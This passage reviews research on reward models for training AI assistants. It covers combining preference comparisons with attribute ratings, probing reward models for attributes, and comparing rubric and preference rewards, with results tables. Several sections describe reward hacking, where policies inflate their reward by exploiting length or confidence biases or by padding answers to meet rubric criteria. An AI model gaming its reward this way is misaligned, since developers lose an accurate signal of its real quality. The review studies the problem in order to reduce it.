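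A more accurate reward model also did not always produce a better assistant. In a later experiment, Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the reward model that had scored 94.1 to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which then scored 80.7 on Arena Hard. The multilingual HelpSteer3 reward model was almost 12 points more accurate on RM-Bench, but the assistant trained with it scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard.

### Learning from both at the same time

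A developer can also train one reward model on both kinds of label at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add the two losses together:

loss = average of −log σ( w · f(chosen) − w · f(rejected) ) + average of Σ_k ( w_k · f(answer) − rating k )²

Here f is the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer, w produces the overall score, and each w_k produces one attribute score. The two averages can cover different prompts and answers, so a large collection of comparisons can supplement a small set of ratings. To score a new answer, the developer can use the overall score, the mean of the attribute scores, or an average of the two.

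Predicting several attributes is meant to make the shared representation more informative. Suppose most winning answers are both longer and more correct than the losing ones. Training only on these comparisons does little to teach a model to distinguish length from correctness. If the model must also predict a rating for each, it needs to represent them separately. However, the comparisons still determine w, so the overall score could still reward length.

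The researchers offer three theoretical results in support. The first links the two losses. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so an error in the scores causes a limited error in the predicted preference:

average error in probability ≤ (1/4) · √( 2 · mean squared error of the scores )

If a typical score is off by 0.4 points, the predicted probability is off by at most 14 percentage points on average. This assumes that the errors on the two answers don't tend to go in opposite directions. If they do, the limit is 20 points. Accurate scores give accurate preference predictions, but a model can predict every preference perfectly even if all its scores are 10 points too high.

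The second result says that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c · overall score − ε

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the attribute ratings and the overall score tend to rise together, and it may be weak in practice because ε could be large. An answer can also have a good average despite a very low correctness score. A plain average of HelpSteer2's attributes also raises an answer's score for verbosity, which NVIDIA's own weighted sums did not.

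According to the third result, with enough data, training on both kinds of label together makes both kinds of score more accurate than training on either kind alone. Similarly, two sets of measurements can give a more accurate estimate of a quantity than one. The result depends on the assumption that a single representation is best for both tasks, and it doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

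In the experiments, the improvements were often large. These models learned from 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2's ratings of about 20,000 answers, or both:

| Base model and score used | Benchmark | One kind of label | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, overall score | RewardBench | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, mean of attribute scores | RewardBench | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, mean of attribute scores | RewardBench | 66.0 | 79.9 |
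| Mistral 7B, mean of attribute scores | RM-Bench | 52.0 | 64.4 |

Some of this improvement must come from having more data on more subjects. The accuracy of the Mistral model's attribute scores on safety questions rose from 54.3% to 83.6%. NVIDIA had removed unsafe prompts and answers from HelpSteer2, so the comparisons probably taught the model about safety, which the ratings hardly covered. To show that mixing formats itself helps, the researchers would need a baseline with the same total number of labels, all in one format. They would also need to try replacing the attribute ratings with a single helpfulness rating, which did slightly better than five attributes in NVIDIA's test.

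### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the joint model was harder to exploit. They trained reward models on one set of prompts, then used them on another set to train a policy with PPO and to select answers with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. They tried n as high as 405. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on data like the new prompts, then scored the results. If the training reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

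With Gemma 2B, the gold score rose steadily for the joint model in both tests. It fell in the best-of-n test for GRM, an earlier method meant to prevent reward hacking, and during PPO for ODIN, which separates length from quality but has no other attributes. This suggests that correctness and the other attributes help in ways that a length score alone doesn't.

Training two separate reward models and averaging their scores worked less well. In the best-of-n test, the pair did worse than a preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak and lowered the average. The joint model avoids this problem by improving the attribute scores. Its overall score also worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so a developer could benefit from the attribute ratings without choosing weights.

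With the stronger Mistral 7B, ordinary preference models showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although the joint model still did better. The gold scores also come from a reward model rather than from people. If that model shares a flaw with the models under test, such as a bias toward confident wording, its scores would rise as the policy exploited the flaw.

### Looking for attributes inside reward models

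A reward model with a single output may still represent separate qualities internally. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench to test this in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model, train a simple classifier on its internal representation, and check whether the classifier can predict an attribute rating. The six attributes are HelpSteer's five plus harmlessness. The classifier sorts answers into two classes in the easy version and three in the hard version.

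The best of the 8-billion-parameter reward models averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline built on the same Llama model scored 75.2% and 62.0%. No reward model ranked near the top on every attribute, which Huo and colleagues see as a reason to train on several objectives.

Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. On the easy version, five quite different reward models all got exactly 90.9% for complexity. This would happen if most answers belonged to one class and the classifiers nearly always predicted it. In that case, the score would be weak evidence of whether a reward model represents complexity.

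The researchers also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs each and used them to train assistants. For every attribute, the reward model's accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the assistant's win rate on that attribute. However, the reward models differed in size and amount of data, and a generally better model would do well on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that improving how a reward model represents correctness makes the assistant more correct. All ten learned from overall preferences, so the experiment also doesn't test whether attribute labels would have worked better.

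A further experiment suggests that attribute labels can also help identify rewards that might be unreliable, without being combined into a score. Huo and colleagues grouped rated answers by their internal representations, then trained an assistant with an ordinary preference reward model but skipped any new answer that was far from every group. The assistant's win rate on AlpacaEval was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for normal training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random.

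### Rubrics, preferences or both

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (October 2026), Xia, Xu and Shi directly compared rubric and preference rewards by training Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers against a rubric for each prompt, and a Skywork reward model supplied the preference score. The table shows Arena-Hard v2.0 results for the best version saved during training and the average over the last third of training, when reward hacking usually appears.

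| Reward | Best | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.75 | 61.75 |
| Rubric, weighted sum | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Rubric, with its qualities balanced | 74.25 | 72.46 |
| Preference score alone | 78.03 | 77.08 |
| Rubric and preference, added | 79.00 | 78.12 |
| Balanced rubric and preference | 79.03 | 78.13 |
| Balanced rubric and preference, overlap removed | 81.20 | 79.58 |

The preference score alone beat the ordinary rubric reward by almost 10 points. Adding the rubric to it gained only about one more point.

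Part of the rubric's deficit came from how the researchers combined its criteria. During training, the total rubric score kept rising, but scores on the conciseness criteria fell as the policy gained points by listing extra material. To balance the rubric, Xia and colleagues sorted its criteria into five broad qualities, put the scores for each quality on a common scale within each group of sampled answers, and averaged them. This halved the gap to the preference score. Averaging the five qualities without rescaling them gave 64.76, which was worse than the ordinary sum.

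The last row uses only the part of the preference score that the rubric scores don't already predict. With one rubric score a and a preference score p, both standardised, and a correlation of ρ between them, this part is

( p − ρ · a ) / √( 1 − ρ² )

The aim is to avoid rewarding the same quality twice, but the formula also changes the weights. If ρ is 0.6, this part equals 1.25p − 0.75a, and adding the rubric score gives 1.25p + 0.25a, so the preference score counts five times as much as the rubric score. Some of the extra 1.5 points could come from relying more on the stronger reward. A plain sum with a higher preference weight would have tested this.

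The experiment favours preferences in other ways too. Arena-Hard scores depend on which answers a model judge prefers overall, which is close to what a preference reward model learns to predict. HealthBench gives rubrics a similar advantage. The preference model had also learned from a separate collection of judgments, so the experiment compares two finished rewards without equalising the human work behind them. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only on chat because they had no suitable preference models for science or medicine.

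Rubrics did better in *Open Rubric System* (2026), where a judge that adapts its criteria to each pair of answers averaged 89.4 on four reward model benchmarks, 5.1 points above the best open reward model that gives a single score. Such a judge has an advantage over one that must use a list written in advance. However, these benchmarks measure how accurately a judge picks the better answer, and NVIDIA's experiments show that this accuracy doesn't reliably predict how good the trained assistant will be.

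### Outcomes nobody has measured

None of these projects trained assistants on matched ratings and comparisons and then had people judge the results. Model judges scored the assistants trained by NVIDIA and by Xia and colleagues, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues used their gold reward model. People did give overall verdicts in Fine-Grained RLHF, but the small lead of its policy over one trained on overall preferences could easily have been due to chance.

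The projects also don't show which format gives better results for the same annotation budget. NVIDIA used the same answers for both formats but didn't equalize the annotators' work, since giving five scores to each of two answers probably takes longer than choosing between them. If an annotator could compare three pairs in the time it takes to rate one, a fair test would give the comparison model three times as much data as the rating model.

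Safety is a more serious gap in the evidence. Separate labels should help most when a more helpful answer is also more dangerous, but NVIDIA removed unsafe material from HelpSteer2. A matched comparison of the two kinds of label on requests for medical or legal advice could give quite different results from one on ordinary chat.

The main practical benefit of separate labels is that a developer can change priorities later without collecting new labels. Benchmarks with one overall score also can't measure this benefit. To do so, researchers would have to change the goal after collecting the labels and record how much extra work each format needed to meet the new goal.
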